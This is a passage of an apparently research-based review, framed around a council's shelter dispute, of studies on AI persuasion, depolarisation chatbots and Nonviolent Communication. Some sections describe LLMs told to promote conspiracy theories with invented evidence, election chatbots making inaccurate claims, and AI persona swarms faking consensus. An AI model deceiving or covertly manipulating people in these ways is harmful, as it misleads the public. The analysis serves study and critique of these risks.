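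The researchers also found that appeals to fear and guilt in the conversations were associated with less change in people. "Othering", which means casting a group as outsiders or villains, was associated with more change, as was making people doubt their surroundings.

Akbulut and colleagues' results don't show that guilt fails or that othering works, because they randomised the instructions but the model produced each cue in response to the conversation. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that nothing will make her accept a shelter on her street. The chatbot tries guilt, and she doesn't move. Her firm opposition caused both the guilt appeal and its failure. Similarly, someone who already distrusts officials may invite remarks that sow doubt, and may have been ready to change sides anyway. Some policies also have more obvious villains than others, which may affect both how often the model uses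 othering and how easily people change their minds.

The researchers described this analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so a few may be due to chance. To measure the effect of guilt appeals, researchers would have to add them at random to otherwise similar conversations.

### Techniques that models use without being asked

An AI-written message may contain persuasive techniques even if the sender did not ask for persuasion. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five LLMs, starting from questions posted on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. When the researchers had not asked for persuasion, all but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 listed techniques.

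The list is very broad, which makes this less alarming than it sounds. The most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of replies, and most people would be glad to get reasons when they ask for advice. Framing, or presenting a matter in a particular light, appeared in 34.3% and deserves more attention from a reviewer. In conversations about mental health, the models used encouragement, which may comfort people but could also confirm a harmful belief.

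Only 63.4% of popular human replies to the same Reddit posts contained any persuasion technique, and 22.6% used logical appeal. People relied more than the models on negative emotions and personal experience, and a few made threats, which the models never did.

When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, framing became more common by 18.4 percentage points, and invitations to reflect fell to 3.7% of replies. An official who adds "make it persuasive" to a prompt may therefore get a draft that gives residents less encouragement to think for themselves. But LLMs played the users as well as the advisers, so the researchers could not show whether any of the techniques they counted changed a real person's mind.

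### Whether a flood of true facts can manipulate

Suppose the council's chatbot gives a resident 37 true facts in favour of the shelter in about 15 minutes. It seems odd to call this manipulation, since she can check any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such persuasion could leave citizens better informed, and rightly say that we should compare it with the campaigning it replaces, much of which is already selective or misleading. The AI's effect also lasted at least as well as that of human persuaders. If the AI had merely overwhelmed people, we might expect its effect to fade faster.

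However, 37 true facts can still give a false picture. If they leave out that the shelter has no staff after midnight, the resident has a lopsided view, just as she would after reading one version of Message B. The number of facts can make this worse, because someone who has just heard 37 of them may assume she has heard everything.

Overload is a separate problem, because few people can weigh a new claim every 25 seconds, let alone check it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants were free to inspect and reject what they read, but they did not do it well.

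Which answer is right depends partly on why extra claims persuade, and the researchers offer three possible explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases, the arguments themselves persuade people. But people may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without considering what the arguments say. A sender who relied on that would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is manipulation even if every fact is correct. The experiments can't separate these explanations. A researcher could test the third by adding true but trivial facts to a message and measuring whether it becomes more persuasive.

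For now, selective use of facts is the easier fault to detect and fix. The council can instruct its chatbot to answer the resident's question with a few relevant facts, include the strongest one against the shelter, and link to the evidence. The chatbot would probably persuade fewer people. In the experiments, limiting the AI to short, slow replies reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points, but it was still as persuasive as coached debaters.

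## How well AI messages reduce hostility between groups

Changing residents' minds about the shelter would not necessarily make people in the two districts like each other more. A council that asks for calm probably wants them to dislike each other less (lower affective polarisation), whether or not their opinions change. Most experiments with AI have involved US Democrats and Republicans, so their results may not apply to neighbours.

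### Four ways to soften people's view of their opponents

One approach is to correct exaggerated beliefs about the other group. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked Democrats to guess, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much a typical Republican cares about the environmental effects of what they buy. Democrats guessed 2.2 on average, while Republicans' own answers averaged 3.7. If mistakes like this cause some of the hostility, telling people the true figure might reduce it.

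However, these beliefs may be too unstable for a correction to last. *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024) reports a finding by Sean Westwood and colleagues that Americans' estimates of the other party's support for violence and undemocratic practices vary greatly over time. People whose estimates change this much may not retain a corrected one either.

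Contact with a member of the other side is an older way to reduce hostility. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500 results, in which contact between groups seemed to work by increasing knowledge, lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, with knowledge mattering least. But people avoid opponents, so researchers have tried having an AI stand in for one.

People can also take the other side's perspective, for example by arguing its case. Or they may meet someone who defies their expectations, such as a Republican who wants stricter gun laws, and stop assuming they can tell what a person thinks from their party. A single conversation can involve all of these mechanisms, so an experiment designed to test one rarely rules out the others.

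### What treatments achieve without an AI opponent

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best benchmark. The researchers invited academics and practitioners to propose ways of reducing hostility between American partisans, received 252 ideas, and tested the 25 most promising on 32,059 people. Most of the 25 were short texts, videos or quizzes.

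Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity. The average reduction was 5.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (about 0.24 SD), and the largest was 10.5 points (about 0.51 SD), based on the control group's standard deviation of 20.5. The strongest treatments showed likeable people with different politics or stressed an identity that both parties share. One treatment, a chatbot that asked people to guess where each party stood on various issues and then corrected them, ranked in the weaker half.

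Reducing animosity did not reliably improve democratic attitudes. Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, by at most 5.8 points, and only five reduced support for partisan violence, by at most 2.8 points. The treatments that most reduced this support were mostly different from those that most reduced animosity. Correcting false beliefs about opponents was among the most effective, which suggests that it can have some immediate benefit even if the beliefs later drift.

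*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average effect of 5.4 points on a similar scale, which faded within two weeks. An AI conversation therefore has to move people by clearly more than five points, or for longer than two weeks, to improve on a video or a page of text. The same researchers consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool but hard to scale, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*. Conversations with a chatbot would be easy to scale, but they may not have the same effect.

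### Talking to a simulated opponent

Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans. The first measured how much people wanted to avoid talking to an opponent. Participants repeatedly chose between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and reflecting on their own death for a varying number of minutes. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of reflection if the opponent was human, and 5.1 minutes if it was an AI.

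The typical person was less reluctant than those averages suggest. The medians were 3.4 and 3.0 minutes, so most people hardly distinguished between the two, and most of the gap between the averages came from a minority who badly wanted to avoid a human. The other four studies tested the conversations themselves.

| Participants | Conversation with the AI opponent | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
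| 500 from both parties | 10 minutes on the environment | Their own earlier ratings | 4.3 points warmer towards the other party |
| 679 Democrats | 10 minutes on the environment | A chat about cats and dogs, or a video game | 12 points warmer |
| 1,069 from both parties | 5 minutes on immigration | A chat about cats and dogs | 67% chose to talk to a real opponent, against 61% |
| 1,104 Democrats | 5 minutes on the environment | A chat about cats and dogs | 9.8 points warmer at once, 1.0 a week later |

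The immediate gains of 10 to 12 points match the best treatment in the megastudy. But Democrats in the 500-person study warmed by only about 5 points after a very similar conversation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Also, unlike people who chatted about cats, those who had just spent ten minutes with a simulated Republican could guess why a researcher was asking how they felt about Republicans, and may have given the answer they thought was wanted.

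After a week, the remaining 1.0-point effect was indistinguishable from zero. Other analyses, some unplanned, found a small lasting effect, mainly among the more extreme half of participants. Both follow-ups involved only Democrats, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts in Republicans.

When the researchers asked the bots the same questions about the environment, both gave more extreme answers than the partisans they represented. The Republican bot scored 3.1 and real Republicans scored 3.7, but the bot was still much closer than Democrats, who had guessed 2.2. Lira Luttges and colleagues conclude that a guide need only be less wrong than the learner. However, the Democratic bot was further off than the Republicans it was informing. Its answers were 0.43 points from those of real Democrats, while Republicans' own guesses had been off by only 0.19. Republicans' beliefs still became slightly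 more accurate on average, perhaps because the bot corrected those who had guessed much too low.

In the two ten-minute studies, the researchers told the model that it was an American consumer who identified with a party, so it could have claimed to be a person. Later instructions forbade this and required the model to be warm, acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, admit where its own side was wrong and stress shared values. The paper describes its bots as typical party members rather than ones engineered to defy stereotypes, which is hard to reconcile with these instructions. The earlier bot had no such instructions and improved Democrats' feelings toward the other party at least as much, though it had twice as long to do so.

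An LLM's ratings of the transcripts suggest that content mattered more than a friendly tone. The simulated opponents differed from the cats-and-dogs bot mainly by contradicting stereotypes, and in one study they were slightly less empathetic. For a council, this is a reason to focus on telling residents what the other district thinks before working on tone.

### Opponents who agree and allies who disagree

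In political conversations, someone from the other party usually also disagrees, so the effects of party and disagreement are hard to separate. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to separate them in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. In September 2025, 1,983 Americans each chose an issue, explained their position and exchanged up to four rounds of messages with the chatbot. It spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

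The researchers compared all other participants with people who had talked to an ally who agreed with them. Their main measure was how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, a gap that averaged 47.5 points at the start.

- An agreeing opponent reduced the gap by 5.3 points, mostly because people felt warmer towards the other party. They also saw that party's position as 11.3 points closer to their own.
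- A disagreeing ally reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt colder towards their own party.
- A disagreeing opponent reduced it by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared among participants who had correctly understood the AI's position.

With the disagreeing ally, measured polarisation fell even though people thought no better of their opponents, which shows how misleading a single measure can be. If a message about the shelter worked like this, residents would get on worse with their own neighbours and no better with the other district.

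Every group had a conversation. Talking to an ally who agrees may have hardened people's feelings. If so, all three effects look larger than they would against a neutral comparison.

When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, the differences in feeling had disappeared, but those who had met an ally who disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their own party. The conversations did not change people's opinions on the issue at any point. They also did not reduce support for partisan violence, although this was already too low to fall much.

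People also disliked the conversations that reduced hostility. They were most satisfied with an ally who agreed with them. Those who met an opponent who agreed with them were less willing to talk politics with that side again, by 0.63 points on a five-point scale, and less inclined to trust AI. If an organisation offered such conversations to the public, few people might volunteer, and those who did would probably be the least hostile already.

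### Arguing one's own side or the other side's

Teachers sometimes ask students to argue for a view they oppose, and studies of classroom debates have found that this reduces polarisation. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also works with an AI. Of the 527 American participants, 469 argued with a chatbot about an issue such as postal voting, typically for 16 minutes. Some defended their own opinion against the AI, while others argued for the opposing view and the AI took their side of the issue. The AI either debated to win or looked for common ground. The remaining 58 people wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view.

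Defending one's own view reduced the difference between people's ratings of the two sides by 0.21 SD more than playing devil's advocate did. It also reduced the difference by 0.33 SD more than writing an essay for one's own side did, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

The AI was no better than an essay at reducing hostility among devil's advocates, and it left them with less understanding of the other side in the moment (by 0.53 SD). Zhu and colleagues suggest that people lose interest in reconsidering a belief when a fluent chatbot defends it for them. A cooperative AI did devil's advocates less harm than a combative one. But 17% of them never argued against the AI, so the experiment may understate how well the exercise can work.

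People who defended their own view also moved towards the AI's position, so warmer feelings and changed opinions occurred together, unlike in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the change of opinion could account for only 15% of the difference in hostility between the two kinds of argument. Still, a council that used this format to "reduce tension" over the shelter would also be persuading residents, and it ought to tell them so.

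In one adverse result, people who defended their view against the AI ended up supporting democratic norms 0.35 SD less than the essay writers did. Almost half of all participants had started with the highest possible score, so the measure could detect declines more easily than improvements.

When participants returned two weeks later to discuss a new topic, the gap between their ratings of the two sides had widened again. The researchers did not check whether the first conversation had a lasting effect on feelings about its own topic. Devil's advocates scored slightly higher on general perspective-taking than before, but this came from an unplanned analysis, and the comparison essay group had only ten people left.

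Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, but the researchers told them the purpose was to collect data for AI training and revealed the real aim afterwards. Hiding the aim is reasonable in an experiment because it discourages people from giving the answers they think researchers want. But a public body that hid its aim from residents in this way would be covertly steering them.

### An AI that speaks for real people

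*GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that spoke for real people, whereas a simulated Republican reflects a model's idea of a Republican. Three Chinese students at Japanese universities discussed how to prevent conflict in a shared dormitory, and the researchers gave the AI their transcript, plan and self-introductions. Groups of Japanese students then worked on the same problem, either by questioning the AI or by reading the same material in a document.

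Only 17 Japanese students took part, and the AI had no statistically significant advantage over the document on any measure. Anxiety about dealing with Chinese students fell by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale in the AI group and by 0.3 in the document group. But the AI group started more anxious, and both groups finished at about 4.1, so the larger fall may only reflect the higher starting point. The students as a whole improved on seven of the eight measures over the session. A council could reasonably try a well-edited document before paying for a chatbot.

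Interviews suggested that the AI and the document had different effects. Some students who used the AI relied on it instead of imagining the Chinese students' position themselves, and several thought of it as a spokesperson rather than as three individuals. Those who read the document found it easier to picture the Chinese students as real people, and some became more eager to meet them. Those who used the AI felt less nervous about meeting them, but no more eager to.

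GroupEnvoy is the most careful of these systems about whom it represents. It had instructions to say it was guessing when it went beyond the transcript. Two of the three Chinese students checked its 30 replies. One judged that 29 matched what the group had said or thought, and the other judged that 28 did. The errors included mixing up the members' life stories. Some Japanese students found it too accommodating, and one said this defeated the purpose of talking to people from another culture. Three students also can't represent all Chinese students in Japan, even if an AI repeats their views accurately.

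### Nonviolent Communication

Someone who wants a calmer message may ask an LLM to use an established method by name. An obvious choice is Nonviolent Communication, which the American psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed. It has more than 900 certified trainers in over 65 countries. Speakers state what they observed, how they feel, what need causes the feeling and what they would like the other person to do. Instead of "You never tell us anything", a resident might write: "Your letter didn't mention night staffing. I'm worried, because I need to feel safe on my street. Would you send me the staffing plan?" The other person must be free to refuse. Listeners try to identify the observation, feeling and need behind an accusation, then ask whether they have understood correctly.

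Lazzari, Jean and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of quantitative studies testing Nonviolent Communication training interventions*, found 31 studies that measured the training's effects. They rated how far the evidence for each outcome can be trusted, which is different from how large the effect is. In comparisons with a control group, certainty was moderate for empathy and communication skills, low for self-compassion, and very low for anger and aggression, the outcomes that matter most in a conflict.

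Many of the studies had no proper control group or did not assign people at random. Almost all relied on self-reports, and someone who has just finished a course on empathy may well report having more empathy even if it has not changed. Many participants were nursing students, patients or prisoners, who were not in dispute with another group.

One randomised trial came closer to studying a conflict between groups. In it, 103 Jewish Israelis received three and a half hours of training, while 117 others learned basket weaving. The trained group scored higher on one measure of empathy immediately afterwards, but not six weeks later. The two groups did not differ, even immediately afterwards, on a measure of empathy specifically for the opposing group.

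All of this evidence concerns people who took a course. Residents who receive a letter in the style of Nonviolent Communication have had no training, and the review does not cover whether reading one would calm them. The format also requires a speaker with feelings to report. If an LLM writes "we feel saddened by the division in our community" for officials who don't feel sad, the letter is insincere and breaks Dowding's rule against appealing to emotions one doesn't share. The useful parts for an institution are the specific observation and the clear request that people can refuse.

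### Warmer feelings, changed behaviour and less conflict

All of these studies asked people about their feelings or their empathy. Far fewer looked at anything else.

| Source | Opinions on the issue | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Voelkel and colleagues | Not measured | One task with real stakes |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Not reported after the conversation | Choice to talk to a real opponent |
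| Kim and colleagues | No change | Only how people wrote to the chatbot |
| Zhu and colleagues | Moved towards the AI's side | Not measured |
| Hata and colleagues | Not measured | Only intentions to meet |
| Lazzari and colleagues | Not reviewed | Almost entirely self-reports |

The best behavioural evidence comes from Lira Luttges and colleagues, who found that 67% rather than 61% of people chose a real conversation with an opponent. They then had to hold the conversation, so the choice had consequences, but the alternative was spending three minutes thinking about death. The result shows that people became a little less reluctant to talk, but it is little evidence that they looked forward to it.

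None of the AI experiments measured whether two groups in a real dispute treated each other better afterwards, for example by sending less abuse or settling the dispute. The closest measure was support for political violence, which is an attitude rather than behaviour. Hata and colleagues cite an earlier study in Afghanistan in which an AI facilitator reduced prejudice and anxiety during live discussions between ethnic groups, but these are not behaviour either. A council that reports a ten-point rise in warmth has therefore not shown that the dispute is closer to ending.

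### Whether a kinder but false picture is manipulation

Suppose the council built a chatbot that spoke for the other district and made its residents sound more reasonable than they are. Hostility might well fall, but the council would still be deceiving residents about their neighbours, which is manipulation on most of the accounts.

Tarsney's measure, the distance between what people believe and what they would believe with full information, helps distinguish the experiments. The Republican bot in the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues made Republicans look worse than they are, but it brought most Democrats closer to the truth. It therefore wasn't deceptive about Republicans in Tarsney's sense.

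The agreeing opponent in Kim and colleagues' experiment is more troubling. The AI took whatever position the participant held, so a Democrat who supported a tariff and one who opposed it could each have met a Republican who agreed. Both might conclude that Republicans were closer to them than they had thought, but they couldn't be equally right. The researchers did not compare these new beliefs with what Republicans really think. Participants rated the agreeing opponent as less representative, though, so they seem to have partly allowed for this.

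This design is a sensible way to isolate a mechanism, which Kim and colleagues say is the value of AI in their study. But they also suggest that AI systems could reduce polarisation by strategically disrupting people's expectations of the other party. If a company did this with invented opponents and didn't tell users how it chose the opponents' opinions, it would be deceiving users on a large scale.

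The false picture could also do practical harm. A resident who believes the other district is ready to compromise may skip the public meeting or give up a demand too early. The district with less influence would probably lose more, because it would find it harder to recover from a bad bargain. Residents who later meet their real opponents may trust both them and the council less than before.

Genuine quotations can mislead in the same way as Message B, for instance if forty people from the other district wrote to the council and the chatbot quoted only the three most generous. The chatbot should say that it is an AI, report how many people hold each view, mark anything it has inferred, and let the people it speaks for check its answers before anyone else reads them. If most of the forty are furious, an accurate chatbot will convey that, and the council would do better to find out why than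 to soften the message.

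## Whether the same tools can mislead and polarise

A chatbot that gives one district a fairer picture of the other could also give it a less fair one. Anyone who approves such a tool should therefore ask how well it would work for that purpose. If it would work equally well, its success is not evidence that its messages are true or fair, and readers have to rely on the model's safeguards, the people who run it or their own judgment for protection.

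For ethical reasons, none of the trials of simulated opponents was designed to make people more hostile. But researchers have reversed the aim in experiments on conspiracy theories and elections.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers then randomly assigned an LLM to argue for or against the theory. After a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, people rated the theory again. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false, so an LLM that argued for one was nearly always misleading someone.

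The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o with the same instructions. The safeguards made almost no difference, since the model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against one.

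These averages don't show that large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. The LLM persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and a smaller number to drop one almost entirely. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the fourth experiment produced the same pattern.

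People were poor at noticing which LLM was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated both as about equally unbiased and thought the one promoting the theory had better arguments and more new information. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, they favoured the LLM that argued against the theory, so people may not generally prefer the misleading one.

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice that the AI had probably given them false information and talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, reached 99% after talking to the LLM, and ended at 10% after the correction.

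The new beliefs were therefore easy to reverse, at least for an AI that had the whole transcript and talked to people within minutes. A resident misled by a campaign isn't told that she has been misled, and anyone who wants to correct her has to guess what the campaign told her.

### What an instruction to be accurate changed

In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but increased belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. In its arguments for the theories, 5.9% of the claims were false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment.

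Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the LLM failed to promote a theory as instructed. This happened in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote one, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of what it had been without the accuracy instruction. However, the comparison between experiments is not randomised, because the researchers recruited the participants separately, and those in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. The comparison within the third experiment, 4.6 points against 11.0, is more reliable.

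Accurate claims can still mislead, as those in Message B do. Among the conversations that promoted a theory in the second experiment, the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the overall average.

Honest persuasion is harder when facts are scarce. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested LLMs in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. Conversations with the LLMs reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by 7.0 and 7.5 points, compared with conversations on an unrelated topic. These conversations also worked better than a list of the known facts.

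After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the LLM relied less on evidence than with older theories. It more often pointed out what nobody knew yet and asked people what would change their minds. The researchers did not test an LLM that promoted theories about either shooting. Someone promoting a theory could invent the missing facts, so the roughly equal effects in the first two experiments on older theories may not hold just after a shocking event.

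### One model that mostly refused

The fourth experiment assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four newer models, which have since been superseded. The models had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. Three of the four models readily promoted the theories.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
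|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

Claude made the fewest false claims yet raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that inaccurate claims had no persuasive advantage.

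The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It openly refused in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of misuse, but someone who wants to mislead people can choose another model, including one without safeguards.

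### What people would say in public

A false belief does more damage if people pass it on, so in the fourth experiment participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The posts were imaginary because, for ethical reasons, the researchers did not want anyone to publish a conspiracy theory.

After an LLM argued against the theory, the share of people who would probably post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2 points. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. The share who would probably post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and by about 4 points with Gemini, which could easily be chance. Among conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against theories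 changed what people would post about three times as much as arguing for them.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can harm their reputation. If so, this advantage for the truth comes from people rather than from the model's safeguards. The difference may also arise partly because people had just chosen a theory they found half plausible, so their first posts may have leaned towards it and left more room to move away. The posts were also imaginary, so they couldn't harm the writer's reputation, and someone posting from an anonymous account has little reputation to lose.

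### Moving voters in either direction

People with no firm view are the easiest to persuade, so an election is a harder test. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned each voter to a chatbot that promoted one of the leading candidates. They ran the experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots were instructed to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the voter's own views.

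Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot campaigning for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one campaigning for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of traditional adverts tested in the two previous elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

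After talking to an AI that tried to persuade them, about one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in 25 in the US, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). A third of the American effect remained after a month. These figures measure stated intentions rather than votes, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and had agreed to talk to it. Outside such experiments, most people can ignore a chatbot, and the title of a later field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), is a reason not to assume that the effects carry over.

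The chatbots moved opinion in both directions without necessarily polarising voters. A chatbot supporting Harris brought Trump voters slightly closer to Harris voters. The chatbots also strengthened existing supporters' views a little, which moves the two sides apart. A party may therefore narrow the gap by sending its chatbot to opponents, or widen it by sending the chatbot only to its own supporters. If both parties targeted the same undecided voters with equally persuasive chatbots, their efforts might largely cancel out.

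However, the chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts. Rand told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Star, that the models were probably repeating patterns in their training data. An instruction to be accurate can only help to the extent that the model can identify accurate claims, and this ability may vary with the side it is arguing for.

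### More civil, and further apart

An LLM can also affect a debate when nobody is running a campaign. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. To allow for seasonal patterns, it compares the change after the release with the change over the same months a year earlier.

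Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), according to whether its phrases were more common in speeches by Democrats or Republicans in Congress. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. After the release, liberal users' comments moved 0.003 further left and conservative users' comments about 0.003 further right. Few comments score far from zero, so by their calculation even this small shift would put a typical partisan comment among the most extreme 30% on its side.

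Over the same period, comments became slightly more civil. Toxicity, a model's estimate of the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173. The language also became slightly less hostile. These changes run against the usual pattern, in which political distance and rudeness rise together.

Both can happen at once because LLMs tend to agree politely with whatever they are answering. Wang and colleagues found that replies with signs of LLM use moved towards the position of the post they answered. A liberal's reply became more liberal if the post was by another liberal, and more moderate if it was by a conservative. The first effect was stronger, and people online mostly talk to their own side.

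Suppose, in an invented example, that comments from supporters of the shelter normally score 65 out of 100 for support, and comments from opponents score 35. The posts they reply to are more extreme. Supporters reply to posts that score 85 from allies and 25 from the other side, while opponents reply to posts that score 15 from allies and 75 from the other side. An LLM moves each reply a quarter of the way towards the post, so a supporter's reply scores 70 when it answers an ally and 55 when it answers an opponent. If four in five replies on each side go to allies, the supporters' average rises to 67 and the opponents' average falls to 33, which widens the gap from 30 points to 34. If half the replies went to the other side, the same LLM would reduce the gap to 25.

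The two changes also happened largely among different people. Polarisation rose most among occasional users, whose comments showed the most signs of LLM use, and civility improved most among frequent users. Even comments that appeared to be human-written became less hostile. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms, which is plausible but hard to prove. The US midterm elections had ended three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so hostility may have fallen anyway. The researchers checked whether the elections could explain the polarisation and found no sign that they did.

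The evidence that the comments changed is stronger than the evidence that LLMs caused the polarisation. Wang and colleagues could not see who used ChatGPT, so they classed the 30% of comments that looked least human as LLM-assisted. Their detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being written by a human, although about three quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT existed. The measure of political slant is also weak, because a reply that merely repeats a post's phrases will seem to share its politics. The study measured what people wrote, and nobody knows whether their beliefs changed.

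A council that judged its own forum by the number of insults could easily misread a similar change. LLM-assisted replies might reduce the insults while the two districts moved further apart.

### How AI personas could fake a consensus

In the shelter dispute, one operator might run AI personas posing as a parent in the school group, a shopkeeper on the high street page and a pensioner in the gardening club. Each persona gives a different reason for supporting the shelter, in the style of its group, and likes the others' posts. A resident who belongs to all three groups sees what look like three different kinds of neighbour reaching the same conclusion, with no sign that the same operator wrote all the posts.

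A fabricated consensus could mislead even someone who reasons soundly. Suppose a resident starts with even odds on whether the shelter will work, and thinks each neighbour is right 60% of the time. Each independent neighbour who posts in favour multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, so ten of them raise the odds to 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1. If one operator had all ten posts written regardless of the truth, and she took them for independent opinions, she would still reach 58 to 1 when the odds should be even.

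The same personas could create conflict. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* describes how agents could give each community its own misleading story and keep groups apart. In the shelter dispute, an operator could invent cruel residents of one district for people in the other district to read about. Exposing the personas might not end the damage, because people may then suspect real neighbours of being bots, and some operators might welcome that confusion.

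A well-meaning organisation that responded with its own swarm would have to either deceive people by inventing neighbours or label its agents honestly, in which case they would no longer look like independent residents. Posts that provoke outrage also tend to spread further than careful ones. The technique therefore works for either aim, but it is more useful to someone willing to deceive.

Much of this is still a forecast. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

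| Capability | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Writing political posts in the voice of an invented person | Experiments show that small, freely available models on ordinary hardware make this faster and cheaper |
| Producing more propaganda without losing credibility | Researchers documented one state-backed campaign whose output rose when it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility |
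| Coordinating many personas that adapt to replies | Simulations demonstrate the components, but their use in real campaigns remains untested |
| Running a large campaign with little human help | Forecast |
| Shifting public opinion or weakening trust in elections | Forecast, and dependent on how platforms respond |

Past operations are a reason for caution about the last forecast. Russia's human-run Twitter campaign of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI would remove some limits on these campaigns, including the cost of staff, but the posts would still have to reach and convince people.

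### Following an AI that appears to be persuaded

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested the social part of this on a small scale. Sasaki and Inaba recruited 480 people in Japan to discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and expressed scepticism at first. In two of those groups it then agreed with the persuader on the third turn, as instructed, and in the other it kept expressing scepticism. Some people also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

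Among people who had chatted with Yuu, those who saw it agree changed their attitude by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than those who saw it stay unconvinced. Their acceptance of the argument jumped on the turn when Yuu agreed.

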